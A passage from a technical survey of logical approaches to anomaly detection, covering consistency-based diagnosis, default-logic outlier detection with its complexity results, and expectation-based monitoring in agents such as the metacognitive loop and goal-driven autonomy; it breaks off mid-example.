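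The same method applies to the Rotterdam–Singapore reports. Suppose the system can retract four assumptions: that the Rotterdam report is correct, that the Singapore report is correct, that the ship keeps below 60 knots, and that its identifier belongs to one ship only. The contradiction depends on all four, so there is one minimal conflict set with four members, and each member is a diagnosis by itself. The alarm comes with a complete list of the assumptions that could be false, but logic alone gives no reason to suspect one more than another.

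### Searching for diagnoses, and an error in the search

A computer could easily test all 32 subsets of the circuit's five components, but 50 components have about 10¹⁵ subsets. Reiter's algorithm builds a tree of candidate sets instead, starting with the empty set. For each candidate, it calls a theorem prover, a program that here tests for consistency, to find out whether every component outside the candidate could be working. If so, the candidate is a diagnosis. If not, the prover returns a conflict set, and the algorithm creates one new branch for each member of it. On the circuit, the search could go like this:

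1. For the empty set, the prover returns {M1, M2, A1}, so the next candidates are {M1}, {M2} and {A1}.
2. {M1} and {A1} pass the test and are diagnoses. For {M2}, the prover returns {M1, M3, A1, A2}.
3. The algorithm discards {M2, M1} and {M2, A1} without a test, because they contain diagnoses that it has already found.
4. {M2, M3} and {M2, A2} pass.

This takes six calls to the prover. The search finds small diagnoses first, so an engineer who thinks triple faults are too unlikely to matter can stop it after the pairs.

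Reiter's algorithm contained an error, which Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson corrected in *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis*. A prover sometimes returns a conflict set that is larger than necessary, such as {a, b} when b alone is in conflict. If the prover later returns {b}, Reiter's algorithm cuts off the branch it had created for a. Greiner and colleagues show that cutting off this branch can lose a diagnosis.

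Their example has the conflict sets {a, b}, {b, c}, {a, c}, {b, d} and {b}, whose minimal hitting sets are {a, b} and {b, c}. The tree reaches {a, b} twice, by adding a then b and by adding b then a. The algorithm keeps one copy and closes the other as a duplicate. When the prover then returns {b}, the algorithm cuts the branch that starts with a, which holds the only remaining copy of {a, b}, so it outputs only {b, c}. The corrected algorithm uses a graph in which both routes lead to the same node, so cutting one route does not remove the node.

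The error does not affect detection, since the contradiction is already established, but it could lead an engineer to replace b and c when a and b are broken. The error cannot occur if the prover returns only minimal conflict sets.

### Ranking the diagnoses and choosing a measurement

De Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, independently developed much the same theory and built it into a program, the General Diagnostic Engine. The program stores each value it derives together with the assumptions behind it, a technique called truth maintenance. In the circuit, it derives X = 6 on the assumption that M1 works, and X = 4 on the assumption that A1 and M2 work. X cannot have both values, so M1, A1 and M2 form a conflict set.

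De Kleer and Williams also added probabilities. The user supplies the chance that each component is faulty, and the program assumes that components fail independently. If each of the five components has a 1% chance of being faulty, the probability that all of them work is 0.99⁵, or about 95%, before anyone measures an output. After each measurement, the program applies Bayes' rule, which eliminates any candidate that predicted a different value and raises the probability of those that predicted the right one. After F = 10 and G = 12, {M1} and {A1} each have a probability of 47.8%, and double faults account for most of the rest.

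To choose the next measurement, the program computes the entropy of the candidates' probabilities,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

which is high when many candidates are about equally likely and low when one dominates. It estimates how much entropy would remain, on average, after each possible measurement, and recommends the one that leaves the least. De Kleer and Williams express the result as a cost, where 1 means that a measurement would provide no information and 0 is ideal. Measuring X costs 0.28, against 0.94 for Y and 0.97 for Z. X is the best choice because it separates the two leading candidates: {M1} predicts X = 4 and {A1} predicts X = 6.

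In their test case, the components that were actually faulty were M2, which output 2 too little, and A2, which output 2 too much. The program proceeded as follows:

| Measurement | Leading diagnosis | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X = 6 | {A1} | 94.2% |
| Y = 4 | M2 must be faulty, along with at least one other component | – |
| Z = 6 | {M2, A2} | 97.0% |

De Kleer and Williams suggest that diagnosis can stop when one candidate's probability approaches a threshold such as 90%, or a higher one if a mistake would be serious. With a 90% threshold, the engineer would have stopped after measuring X and replaced A1, which was working. The 94.2% was reasonable given the assumptions, since single faults are much more common than double ones, but one more measurement was enough to show that the diagnosis was wrong.

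The assumption that components fail independently is often doubtful outside a circuit. A dust storm can block several neighbouring rain gauges at once, and a counterfeit GPS signal can mislead every ship in an area. In such cases, a double fault may be nearly as likely as a single one. De Kleer and Williams say their approach could handle dependent faults, but only with a lot of data on how components fail together.

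Bertossi describes a method from the theory of actual causation for ranking components without failure rates. A component's *responsibility* is 1/(1 + n), where n is the smallest number of other components that must also be assumed faulty to restore consistency. In the circuit, M1 and A1 have a responsibility of 1, while M2, M3 and A2 have ½. This ranking also favours single faults, so in de Kleer and Williams's test case it would have put both faulty components in the lower group.

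A measurement can also eliminate every diagnosis found so far. Reiter considers what would happen if Y were measured as 5 in the original circuit. All four diagnoses imply that Y is 4 or 6, so this measurement would rule them all out. Four new ones would replace them, each consisting of M2, either M1 or A1, and either M3 or A2. The engineer would then know that M2 is faulty, but would have to look for three faults instead of one or two.

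### Faults that nobody foresaw

The best argument for the consistency view is that it can detect a new kind of fault the first time it occurs. The system needs only a description of normal behaviour, not examples of past anomalies or an estimate of how often a reading occurs. Lucas (1997) points out in *Symbolic diagnosis and its formalisation* that nobody has experience of a new device's faults. Its designers do know how it should work, though. A single observation that contradicts their description is enough to show that something is wrong, and the conflict sets narrow down where the fault is.

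The main alternative is abductive diagnosis, which uses models of the faults themselves. For example, a doctor who knows which symptoms each disease causes can look for diseases that would produce a patient's symptoms. This gives a fuller explanation, but it works only for faults that somebody has modelled. Williams argues that lists of known faults are never complete, citing four lost Mars missions, including the Mars Climate Orbiter and the Mars Polar Lander. If none of a component's known faults fits the symptoms, an abductive system rules the component out, even if it has failed in a new way. A consistency-based system keeps that component among the candidates because it makes no assumption about how a faulty component behaves.

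Real failures can also involve several faults or produce symptoms far from their cause. On the space shuttle flight STS-93, a liquid hydrogen leak led to symptoms that included a hot engine, low thrust and low liquid oxygen. The hydrogen cooled the engine, so losing some of it made the engine run hot and use more oxygen. No sensor detected the leak directly, so someone had to infer it from how the engine works.

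Assuming nothing about faults may produce physically absurd diagnoses. {M2, M3} requires one multiplier to output 2 too little and another to output 2 too much, yet under the theory it is as acceptable a diagnosis as a pair of burnt-out chips. Williams describes a compromise in which each component has a normal mode, some known failure modes, and an "unknown" mode with no rules. In an example with three inverters in a row, each can be normal, stuck at 0, stuck at 1, or unknown, which gives 64 combinations. After one wrong output, 42 of them remain consistent. Some explain the output fully, while others only locate the fault. The compromise can still handle new faults and also explains familiar ones, so it seems better than either pure method when some fault models are available.

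### When the description is wrong

The false statement behind a contradiction may be in SD, which the method never questions. Lucas states that this kind of diagnosis assumes an accurate and correct model. De Kleer and Williams explain that whether to question the model or the physical system depends on the task. An engineer troubleshooting a circuit takes the design as correct and looks for broken parts, while a scientist may face the same contradiction but takes the physical system as correct and looks for errors in the theory.

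The diagnosis depends as much on the list of components that can fail as on the rules. Bertossi's example circuit allows gates to fail but not wires, which Bertossi describes as a modelling choice, so the system will attribute the effects of a broken wire to a faulty gate. Reiter acknowledges a similar limit with bridge faults, which are accidental connections between parts of a circuit, because the theory requires a fixed list in advance of everything that might fail. Likewise, if a designer treats "one identifier belongs to one ship" as a fixed rule, the system will raise an alarm when two ships share an identifier, but it will wrongly diagnose either a false report or a ship sailing at 5,000 knots.

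Some faults produce no contradiction. An inverter stuck at 1 behaves correctly as long as its input is 0. If the faults in M2 and A2 had cancelled out at both outputs, instead of only at G, measuring the outputs would not have revealed them. An observation can also be odd without contradicting any rule, as the ferry at Dunkirk was, so the consistency view covers only some of what people would want a monitor to notice.

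Noise causes the opposite problem by producing contradictions where nothing is broken, as the ships' positioning errors did. A rule can allow for noise by giving a range, such as 0 to 0.4 inches of rain in five minutes for a working gauge. Tematelewo notes that such ranges have to be wide, because a value that is normal at one station may be far too high at another, and wide ranges miss faults.

Tematelewo's solution is to define inconsistency statistically. A gauge's reading is inconsistent with its neighbours' if, given theirs, the probability of a reading at least that extreme is below a threshold α. In a worked example, gauges A and B report no rain for five days, while C, D and E report rain on four of them. The tests amount to four conflict sets: {A, C}, {B, D}, {A, D} and {A, E}. The smallest hitting sets are {A, B} and {A, D}. Tematelewo chooses {A, B} because a blocked gauge reports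 zero, whereas D reported rain.

This catches two neighbouring gauges that fail together and so appear to confirm each other. Tematelewo found that existing methods did well on isolated blocked gauges but had trouble with large clusters of them. Two of the new methods detected clustered faults better than the existing ones. Both replace the yes-or-no test with a degree of trust in each gauge, so an alarm is no longer a proof. They lower a gauge's trust step by step when its readings fit badly, and the less a gauge is trusted, the less it counts in judging the others.

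### The cost of checking consistency

Checking consistency can take a very long time. In propositional logic, where statements are built from elementary ones with "and", "or" and "not", it is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check whether a given interpretation makes all the statements true, but every known method of finding one takes exponential time on some inputs. With 300 elementary statements there are about 10⁹⁰ interpretations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In first-order logic, which can also express statements about all or some objects, no procedure can decide consistency for every set of statements, as Reiter notes.

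Finding the diagnoses takes additional computation. Siddiqi and Huang point out that the number of diagnoses can grow exponentially with the number of components, although only one matches the actual faults.

These are worst cases, and engineered systems are usually easier. De Kleer and Williams observe that designers limit how components interact, so most conflicts involve a few neighboring components. They report that in practice the work tends to grow with the square or cube of the number of potential faults. Reiter adds that many useful restricted languages, such as the equations of digital circuits, allow a definite answer.

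A system can also save time by searching less thoroughly. If the General Diagnostic Engine misses some conflicts, it keeps more candidates than necessary but never eliminates a correct one. Missing a conflict may mean missing an anomaly, but it does not cause a false alarm. Other shortcuts are riskier because they can miss the true fault. Rodler (2022), in *How should I compute my candidates?*, compares many diagnosis algorithms and finds that those that may miss diagnoses are often faster, but advises against them for aircraft, medical knowledge bases and security software, where a missed fault could have serious consequences.

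Recent work relies heavily on satisfiability solvers, programs that can solve many large practical problems despite poor worst-case performance. *Model-Based Diagnosis with Multiple Observations* (2025) uses them to diagnose faults in C programs and Boolean circuits, where several failed tests may be available. One algorithm it covers proposes a smallest hitting set and checks it against each observation separately. If the set fails to explain an observation, the solver returns a new conflict, and the algorithm proposes another set. *A Unified Framework for Runtime Verification and Model-Based Diagnosis in LOLA* (2026) combines diagnosis with runtime verification, which checks a program against a formal specification while the program runs. The number of candidate sets still doubles with each added component.

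Other researchers have kept the hitting sets but replaced the logic that produces the conflicts. In *An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis* (2026), a neural network detects the anomalies, a further step turns its alarms into conflict sets, and a solver finds the minimal diagnoses. Nobody has to write a system description by hand, but the diagnoses are only as reliable as the network's alarms.

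*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) applies the method to claims in ordinary language. A language model judges whether a group of claims is consistent. If it is not, the algorithm tests smaller groups until it has isolated a compact conflict, and then deletes a small set of claims that includes at least one from every conflict found. The language model's judgements account for most of the computation, so the algorithm is designed to use as few as possible. For a conflict among a handful of claims, the number of judgements grows only logarithmically with the total number of claims. Unlike a correct solver, whose finding of inconsistency is a proof, a language model can be mistaken, which could lead the algorithm to delete a true claim that contradicted nothing.

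## The default-reasoning view: an anomaly is unexpected but not contradictory

*Outlier Detection using Default Logic* (Angiulli, Ben-Eliyahu-Zohary and Palopoli, 2003) gives an example of an anomaly that a consistency check can miss. A man is feeling his way along the street with a stick, and a passer-by takes him to be blind. Something falls out of his bag, and he finds it at once without probing around for it. The passer-by has good reason to be suspicious, but what she saw doesn't contradict her beliefs. She believes only that blind people *normally* have to search for what they drop, and this man may have been lucky.

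*Outlier Detection by Logic Programming* argues that observations can be anomalous without logically contradicting the background knowledge. Its method finds anomalies by comparing what the system concludes with and without certain observations, which requires rules that allow exceptions.

### Default rules and "not"

Reiter proposed a logic for such rules in 1980, seven years before his theory of diagnosis. A default rule has the form

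α : β / γ

and means "if the system knows α, and β is consistent with its conclusions, conclude γ". Often β and γ are the same statement. "Birds normally fly", for example, becomes

Bird(x) : Fly(x) / Fly(x).

Given only that Tweety is a bird, a system with the default rule that birds fly infers that Tweety flies. If the system is also given the observation that Tweety does not fly, the rule no longer applies and the system no longer draws that conclusion. No contradiction arises, so a consistency check does not flag the observation.

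Default rules can also conflict. Suppose the system has rules that birds normally fly, that penguins are normally birds, and that penguins normally do not fly. Given that Pini is a penguin, it can conclude either that Pini flies or that Pini does not, depending on which rule it applies first. Each maximal set of conclusions the system can reach is an *extension*, and a default theory entails whatever appears in all its extensions.

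Logic programs express exceptions with the word "not". The rule

Up(x) ← Computer(x), not Down(x)

means that a computer is up if the system cannot derive that it is down. This is the closed-world assumption from the start of the report. The counterpart of an extension is a *stable model*, a set of conclusions that reproduces itself: if the system uses the set to settle every "not" and then derives all that follows, it gets the same set back. The two rules "working if not failed" and "failed if not working" have two stable models, one for each outcome.

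### Outliers and witnesses

Let R be the rules and OBS the observations. A set of observations O is an *outlier* if there is a non-empty set of other observations W, its *witness*, such that

1. R and OBS without W entail that every statement in W is false;
2. R and OBS without W and O do not entail this.

If the system had never received the witness, it would have concluded the opposite, but it would have had no grounds for that conclusion if it had not received the outlier either. The outlier therefore makes the witness unexpected.

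The standard example in *Outlier Detection by Logic Programming* is a traveller in Australia who sees a mammal, Donald, and takes it for a platypus, although it seems to be giving birth. Platypuses lay eggs. The paper encodes this knowledge as

Platypus(x) ← Mammal(x), not GiveBirth(x).

The three observations, that Donald is a mammal, is a platypus and is giving birth, are consistent with the rule. If we remove the observation that Donald is a platypus, the system cannot derive it from the other two, because the birth blocks the rule, so "Donald is a platypus" counts as false. If we also remove the birth, the rule applies and the system derives that Donald is a platypus. The birth is the outlier, and "Donald is a platypus" is its witness.

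The example satisfies the definition, but the rule is a strange one. It classifies every mammal that nobody has seen giving birth as a platypus, including tomcats. What the traveller knows is closer to the default rule

Platypus(x) : ¬GiveBirth(x) / ¬GiveBirth(x),

which means that platypuses normally do not give birth. With this rule, the roles are reversed. If the system leaves out the birth, it concludes that Donald is not giving birth. If it also leaves out "Donald is a platypus", it no longer concludes this. The outlier is now "Donald is a platypus", which suggests that the traveller has misidentified the animal, not that the traveller has misjudged what it is doing. Both suspicions are reasonable, but which one the system reports depends on the direction in which somebody wrote the rule.

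Angiulli and colleagues write rules that infer a thing's normal behaviour from its kind. In their main example, "Tweety is a bird" is the outlier and "Tweety does not fly" is the witness. The observation that Tweety is beautiful is irrelevant because leaving it out changes nothing. An outlier is not necessarily false, since Tweety may well be a bird. They suggest that the system report the case to an engineer, who might add that Tweety is a penguin.

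The definition also covers the ferry. Given the rule that the Dover–Calais ferry is normally on its route, the witness is "this ship is off its route" and the outlier is "this ship is the Dover–Calais ferry". This outlier would be a useful hint if another ship were using the ferry's identifier, but it would be misleading if a storm had driven the ferry off its route.

A witness sometimes needs more than one member. Suppose July weekends in a Californian town normally have neither traffic jams nor rain, and one July weekend has both. If the system leaves out only the jam, the rain still blocks the rule, so the system can't conclude that the roads are clear. The rule applies, and the jam and rain both look unexpected, only when the system leaves out both.

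### Two machines down

*Outlier Detection by Logic Programming* gives the example of a program that monitors a computer network. A source machine, s, is up. Any other computer is down if none of the machines that feed it is up, and a computer that is not down is up. Every route from s to d, e, f, g and t passes through c. The observations are that a and c are down and b, d, e, f, g, h and t are up.

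From the rules alone, the program would conclude that a and c are both up, so both reports are unexpected, but only "c is down" is an outlier. Its witness is the set of five reports that d, e, f, g and t are up. Without those reports, the program concludes that all five machines are down, since c is their only link to the source. If the report on c is also left out, it concludes that all six machines are up. The report on a has no such witness, because leaving it out changes the conclusion about a but does not make any other unexpected observation derivable.

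The paper treats this support as protection against an incomplete knowledge base. The rules cover only connections, but a computer can also go down because of an internal failure, so the report on a may be correct. An internal failure could explain c's state too, but not why five machines that depend on c are still running. The observations therefore give a reason to doubt the report on c, beyond the rules' failure to predict it.

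The test can still cast doubt on a correct report. If someone had installed a backup cable around c without recording it, c could be down while the other five machines stayed up. The five reports are also not independent evidence, because the same unrecorded cable would explain them all. The definition doesn't require five reports anyway, since one from a machine directly behind c would be enough.

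The paper considers a related case in which the knowledge base does include the alternative route. An old computer, c′, has the same connections as c and sometimes fails, and nobody has observed its state. This gives two stable models, one with c′ up and one with c′ down. Under *cautious* reasoning, which accepts only what holds in every stable model, c is not an outlier, because c′ may be keeping the other machines connected. Under *brave* reasoning, which accepts what holds in at least one stable model, c is an outlier, because c′ may be down. The paper recommends brave reasoning for diagnosis, where the aim is to find everything that might be wrong, and cautious reasoning for combining databases.

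The test is also better at finding reports to doubt than machines to repair. If machine a has failed, a technician needs to know, but the test leaves out the report "a is down". A network operator would therefore want a list of all unexpected reports as well as the outliers.

Different readers can draw different conclusions from the same outlier. In one example, a bank approves loans above €50,000 only if a reliable party guarantees them, but it has approved a loan of €57,000 whose guarantor is on an outside agency's list of unreliable parties. The outlier is the agency's entry for the guarantor, and the witness is the approval. *Outlier Detection by Logic Programming* takes this to mean that the bank did not trust the agency, but an auditor might suspect that an employee broke the rule.

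### Turning outliers into contradictions

A defender of the consistency view might reply that the network's designer left out some constraints. *Outlier Detection by Logic Programming* considers this reply. Suppose the designer adds that no computer is both up and down, and that a computer with a working connection to the source must be up. The reports on a and c now both contradict the knowledge base, and a consistency-based diagnosis that can retract reports will retract both, which loses the difference between them.

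A more detailed model can recover it. Using Reiter's method, the designer could let the system retract the assumptions that a machine has no internal fault and that a report is correct. A broken machine and a false report are then equally simple explanations for a, with one fault each. For c, a false report is still one fault, but a broken machine requires six, because the reports from the five machines behind it must also be false. A system that prefers fewer faults will favor a false report as the explanation for c and leave a undecided, much as the outlier test does.

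Constraints can therefore work in this example, but the designer has to foresee that machines fail internally and that reports can be false, and write both possibilities into the knowledge base. The outlier test needed only the description of normal operation. According to the paper, there is also no general recipe for such translations, because they depend on what the rules mean in each application. Simply turning every default rule into a strict one removes the exceptions that made default rules useful, so every diverted ferry would contradict the knowledge base.

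The outlier test also resembles abduction, which looks for hypotheses that would explain given observations. Angiulli and colleagues prove this connection for theories in which each default rule's justification is the same as its conclusion. In these theories, a single observation is an outlier with witness W exactly when it is a minimal explanation, given the other observations, of why the theory entails the opposite of W. For example, the fact that Tweety is a bird explains why one would expect Tweety to fly. But abduction starts with a known set of things to explain, whereas outlier detection has to find the witness as well as the outlier. Belief revision normally begins with an inconsistency, and here there is none.

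### Keeping unrelated observations out

The definition allows irrelevant observations in both sets. In the network, the pair "a is down" and "c is down" is formally an outlier too, with the same five reports as its witness. Leaving out both reports leads to the conclusion that the five machines are up, just as leaving out the report on c alone does, so the report on a contributes nothing.

One remedy in *Outlier Detection by Logic Programming* is to look for the outlier with the fewest members. The paper's example is Nino, a dark-haired footballer from southern Italy who joins a Finnish team and finds that everyone else in the hall is blond. The definition could make Nino the outlier, or it could make all his colleagues the outlier and Nino's appearance the witness. Choosing the outlier with the fewest members selects Nino. Reiter's kind of minimality does not decide between the two, because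 it excludes a set only if a smaller outlier lies inside it, and neither set contains the other.

The smallest outlier is a sensible choice when errors are rare and independent, but it can be the wrong choice when many observations share a fault. For example, if a counterfeit GPS signal misleads a group of ships, the smallest outlier may be the one ship that reports its position correctly.

Angiulli, Ben-Eliyahu-Zohary and Palopoli, in *Outlier detection in default logics*, use the notion of a *strong* outlier to keep irrelevant facts out of the witness. Suppose birds normally fly and students normally take exams, but Tweety does not fly and a student named Ann takes no exams. Under the original definition, these two exceptions together are a witness for the outlier "Tweety is a bird". Without these exceptions, the system concludes that Tweety flies and that Ann takes exams. If it also leaves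 out "Tweety is a bird", it no longer concludes that Tweety flies, and losing one of the two conclusions is enough. For a strong outlier, removing the outlier must remove the contrary conclusion for every member of the witness, so the fact that Ann takes no exams can't be included.

### How hard outliers are to find

A program that looks for outliers has to decide whether each observation belongs to the outlier, to the witness or to neither. The network's nine observations allow 3⁹, or about 20,000, arrangements, and fifty would allow about 7 × 10²³. *Outlier Detection by Logic Programming* shows that how many of these arrangements a clever method can avoid trying depends on how the rules use "not".

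| Rules | Does any outlier exist? | Is a given pair an outlier and its witness? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without "not" | Never | Never |
| Stratified | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| General | Complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy | One NP question and one co-NP question |

Removing an outlier has to make a new conclusion possible, but if the rules don't use "not", removing observations can only remove conclusions. Such rules can't produce contradictions either, so neither kind of anomaly can occur in a knowledge base that has only these rules.

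In a *stratified* program, the statements form layers, and every "not" refers to a lower layer than the rule's conclusion. Such a program has exactly one stable model, which a computer can find in polynomial time, or time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the program's size. Checking a proposed outlier and witness is therefore fast, but finding them is NP-complete, like the satisfiability problem in the previous section.

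General programs can have many stable models, so even the check becomes hard. It combines an NP question, where one example can prove the answer is "yes", with a co-NP question, where one example can prove the answer is "no". For instance, under cautious reasoning, a single stable model in which a statement fails shows that the statement does not hold in all of them. Deciding whether any outlier exists is complete for the *second level of the polynomial hierarchy*. This class contains the problems that a computer could solve by guessing an answer and checking it, as in NP, if it could also solve any NP problem in a single step. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class.

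Most of the difficulty lies in finding the witness. Already suspecting a particular observation does not make the problem easier in the worst case, because deciding whether it is an outlier is as hard as deciding whether any outlier exists. If the witness is known and the outlier has at most some fixed number of members, the problem can be solved in polynomial time for stratified programs. When the rules contain variables, as the loan rule does, the search for outliers stays in the same complexity classes even if a bank keeps its rules fixed and only the data grow.

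Default logic can be harder still. Angiulli and colleagues show in the 2003 report that for unrestricted default rules, deciding whether an outlier exists is complete for the third level of the hierarchy. The problem involves three nested searches: for the outlier and witness, for the extensions, and for the ordinary logical proofs within each extension. Most statistical methods, by contrast, find outliers in a table of data in polynomial time. Angiulli and colleagues point out that a system can often run these searches offline. The approach suits an overnight database check better than a live alarm.

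### Restrictions that make the search fast

To find easier cases, both papers on default logic study *normal unary* rules. Such a rule has at most one condition, which must be a positive statement, and concludes a single statement or its negation. This definition includes "birds normally fly" but excludes "adults with an income normally work", which has two conditions. Finding outliers is still NP-complete with these rules. Angiulli and colleagues concluded in 2003 that the search takes polynomial time if the rules also contain no loops, meaning that no statement depends on itself through a chain of rules. They argued that the smallest witness for a single-observation outlier then always has one member, so a program could try every pair of observations.

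A later theorem by Angiulli and colleagues contradicts this for the original definition. Even without loops, a single-observation outlier may need a witness large enough to encode a satisfiability problem, and deciding whether a given set of observations is an outlier is still NP-complete. The one-member limit does hold for strong outliers. If the rules have only small loops, in which at most c statements depend on one another, a smallest witness for a strong outlier has at most c members, and deciding whether a given set is a strong outlier takes polynomial time. If loops can be any size, this decision is also NP-complete.

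Their algorithm lists all strong outliers with at most k members in time proportional to 2ᶜ · nᵏ⁺³, where n is the size of the theory. For single-observation outliers, doubling the size of the theory makes the search about sixteen times longer. But if k can grow with the input, deciding whether a strong outlier of that size exists is NP-complete again. Angiulli and colleagues prove this using the hitting-set problem, which also arises in Reiter's diagnoses.

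Normal unary rules can still express useful questions, such as whether one machine in a network is reachable from another, but the database must list both the pairs of machines that have a direct link and the pairs that don't. The bank's loan rule has several conditions, so it does not fit the format directly.

### Using existing solvers

Nobody has to write a special search program for the harder cases. *Outlier Detection by Logic Programming* shows how to translate the task into a new logic program for existing solvers, such as DLV and Smodels, that compute stable models. For a stratified program, the translation works as follows:

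1. It makes two copies of the rules, one for each condition in the definition of an outlier.
2. For each observation, it adds rules that let the solver guess whether the observation belongs to the outlier, to the witness or to neither.
3. The first copy receives all observations outside the guessed witness. The second receives those outside both the witness and the outlier.
4. Constraints reject any guess that puts an observation in both sets. They also reject a guess if the first copy derives a member of the witness, or if the second derives none.

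Each stable model of the new program corresponds to one outlier and its witness, and every such pair has a stable model. To find the smallest outliers, the translation adds a penalty for each observation in the outlier, and the solver minimises the total penalty.

General programs need a more expressive target language. Ordinary logic programs can encode only NP problems without becoming exponentially larger, and the search for outliers here is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The paper therefore translates the search into *disjunctive* programs, whose rules can conclude "a or b" without specifying which. Solvers such as DLV and GnT accept these programs, but the worst-case difficulty remains.

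## The expectation view: an anomaly is a failed prediction by an acting agent

In the expectation view, an anomaly is a failed prediction by an agent that acts on the world, such as a robot or a program that steers a ship. The agent can predict the result of each action before taking it, then compare the prediction with what it observes. It leaves its other beliefs unchecked until one of them matters to what it is doing. It can therefore check much less than consistency checks and outlier searches do, which need a lot of computation partly because any statement in the knowledge base might be involved.

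### The metacognitive loop

*Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (Anderson and Perlis, 2005) offers this idea as a remedy for brittleness, the tendency of a system built for specific tasks to fail completely when conditions differ even slightly from those its designers foresaw. One example is a driverless vehicle in the DARPA Grand Challenge, a robot race, that kept trying to drive through a fence it could not see. Another is a satellite that received an order to turn away from Earth to look at something, but no order to turn back. After turning, it could not receive further commands.

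Neither machine needed a rule about fences or forgotten commands. If the vehicle had expected to move forward, or the satellite had expected frequent contact with Earth, the failed expectation would have shown that something was wrong. Anderson and Perlis propose a *metacognitive loop*, in which a system monitors and corrects its own behaviour in three steps:

1. **Note.** The system compares its expectations with what happens.
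2. **Assess.** It matches the anomaly against a list of known types, each with possible responses.
3. **Guide.** It puts a response into effect and monitors whether the response works.

If nothing on the list matches, the system can ask for help, try things at random, or give up and work on something else. Anderson and Perlis argue that noticing a problem is useful even if the system cannot tell what the problem is.

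They represent failed expectations as contradictions. Suppose B is waiting in a restaurant and expects to see A at noon. At noon, a rule turns this expectation into the belief "B sees A", which contradicts B's observation, "B does not see A". The system classifies the contradiction as a missed appointment and picks the first response on its list, phoning A. This approach applies the earlier logical definition of an anomaly to a few predictions instead of the whole knowledge base.

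Since a full consistency check is not always possible, Anderson and Perlis use *active logic*, in which each inference takes one time step and the system believes only the conclusions it has already drawn. A rule detects direct contradictions, in which the system believes both a statement and its negation. The system can then set both aside before it derives nonsense from them. An indirect contradiction goes undetected until further inference produces a direct one. Anderson and Perlis accept this delay because an agent can only act on conclusions it has reached.

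*The metacognitive loop I* (Anderson, Oates and colleagues, 2006) adds an argument for monitoring the system more than the world. The world is too large to model completely, and nobody knows in advance which parts of it will matter. The system's own performance is easier to model, and changes that harm the system will show up in its performance. But monitoring performance misses changes that create opportunities. If something valuable appears in a place the agent has learned to avoid, the agent's performance stays the same and nothing alerts it.

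### An early experiment with changing rewards

Anderson and colleagues tested the loop on Q-learning, a method in which a program learns from rewards which action is best in each situation. Their learner moved around an 8 × 8 grid with a reward in each of two opposite corners. It moved at random 5% of the time and otherwise made the move it rated highest. After 10,000 turns, they abruptly changed the rewards, for example by swapping a reward of 10 with a penalty of 10. They tried 22 such changes, ran each 20 times, and measured the average reward over the next 10,000 turns as a fraction of the best possible.

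An ordinary Q-learner eventually adapts by itself, but it performed worse after larger changes. The correlation between its performance and the size of the change, measured on a scale the researchers devised, was −0.85. They compared the Q-learner with five learners that responded after three violated expectations.

| Learner | Response | Performance after the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | None beyond ordinary learning | 0.530 |
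| Simple | Discards everything it has learned and starts again | 0.545 |
| Sensitive | The same, but also monitors the time between rewards and the average reward | 0.546 |
| Steady exploration | Makes 80% of its moves at random for 2,000 turns | 0.510 |
| Decaying exploration | Starts at 80% random moves and falls to 5% over 2,000 turns | 0.526 |
| Sophisticated | Starts again after serious anomalies and explores more after minor ones | 0.567 |

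The best learner improved on the standard one by about 7%. Starting again helped after large changes but hurt after small ones. When rewards of 19 and 21 were swapped, the old behaviour was still nearly right, but the simple learner discarded it. The sensitive learner overreacted to minor problems, and in some runs it went through three or four sets of learned behaviour. Detecting a change therefore helped little unless the learner also sensibly assessed how serious it was.

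The sophisticated learner sometimes underestimated large changes. If a corner's penalty had become a reward, the learner rarely visited that corner and had little evidence of the change. The ranking also depends on how long the test lasts. Over the final 2,000 turns, the learner with steady exploration scored 0.70 and the standard one 0.60, because the early exploration had begun to raise its score.

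Anderson and colleagues summarise the trade-off in a formula. Leaving aside the cost of running the monitor, the loop improves performance when

D · V > F · I,

where D is the number of real changes detected, V the average benefit of responding to one, F the number of false alarms, and I the average cost of an unnecessary response. A system in a noisy but stable world may be better off without the loop.

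### Goal-driven autonomy

A failed prediction can also be a reason to want something different. In 2010, Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, presented ARTUE, an agent that reconsiders its goals when something unexpected happens. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, describes the underlying model, *goal-driven autonomy*. A planner supplies a sequence of actions along with the state it expects after each one, and the agent then works through four steps. Suppose it commands a naval convoy that is delivering equipment when an escort detects an unknown vessel:

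1. **Discrepancy detection.** The agent compares its observations with the expected state. The plan did not predict another vessel, so there is a discrepancy.
2. **Explanation.** It looks for a possible cause, such as a hostile ship lying in wait.
3. **Goal formulation.** It creates a goal in response, such as identifying the vessel.
4. **Goal management.** It decides which of its goals to pursue now. It might hold the convoy and send the escorts to investigate, or abandon the delivery and return to port.

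Ordinary replanning would only look for another way to deliver the equipment. The explanation step resembles diagnosis, and ARTUE performed it using truth maintenance, as the General Diagnostic Engine did. Aha notes that the model doesn't prescribe algorithms for any of the steps. The model also has no explicit process for suspending or revising a goal whose plan has become impossible, so his group developed a fuller model of how goals progress, change and end.

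Researchers disagree about whether an agent needs separate machinery for goals. McKenney and Ruml (2023), in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, argue that a good planner is enough. Their agent commands a warship that protects cargo ships from hidden submarines. It has a list of costs, such as 1 for each move and 80 for a destroyed cargo ship, instead of a list of goals. Before each move, it samples 30 possible versions of the world, plans five steps ahead in each, and chooses the action with the lowest average cost. In 200 random worlds, this agent had lower costs than agents that followed fixed patrols or reacted to attacks. It also began to patrol without being programmed to.

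McKenney and Ruml did not run ARTUE itself, so the experiment shows that explicit goals are unnecessary in this game but doesn't show that planning is better. Their agent still has to update its set of possible worlds after each observation, and they say this update does the detecting and explaining. The sampled worlds contain only the kinds of ship and submarine that the designers modelled, so the agent, like Ortoleva's with its fixed list of theories, cannot plan for any other kind of threat.

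### Five kinds of expectation

*Is Everything Going According to Plan?* (Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder, 2019) compares several proposals from research on such agents for what an agent should expect. It describes each action by its preconditions, which must hold before the action, and its effects, which hold afterwards.

Consider a service boat that has to light two beacons, A and B. It starts at A. Lighting a beacon means opening its cabinet, which stays open. The plan is:

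1. Light A.
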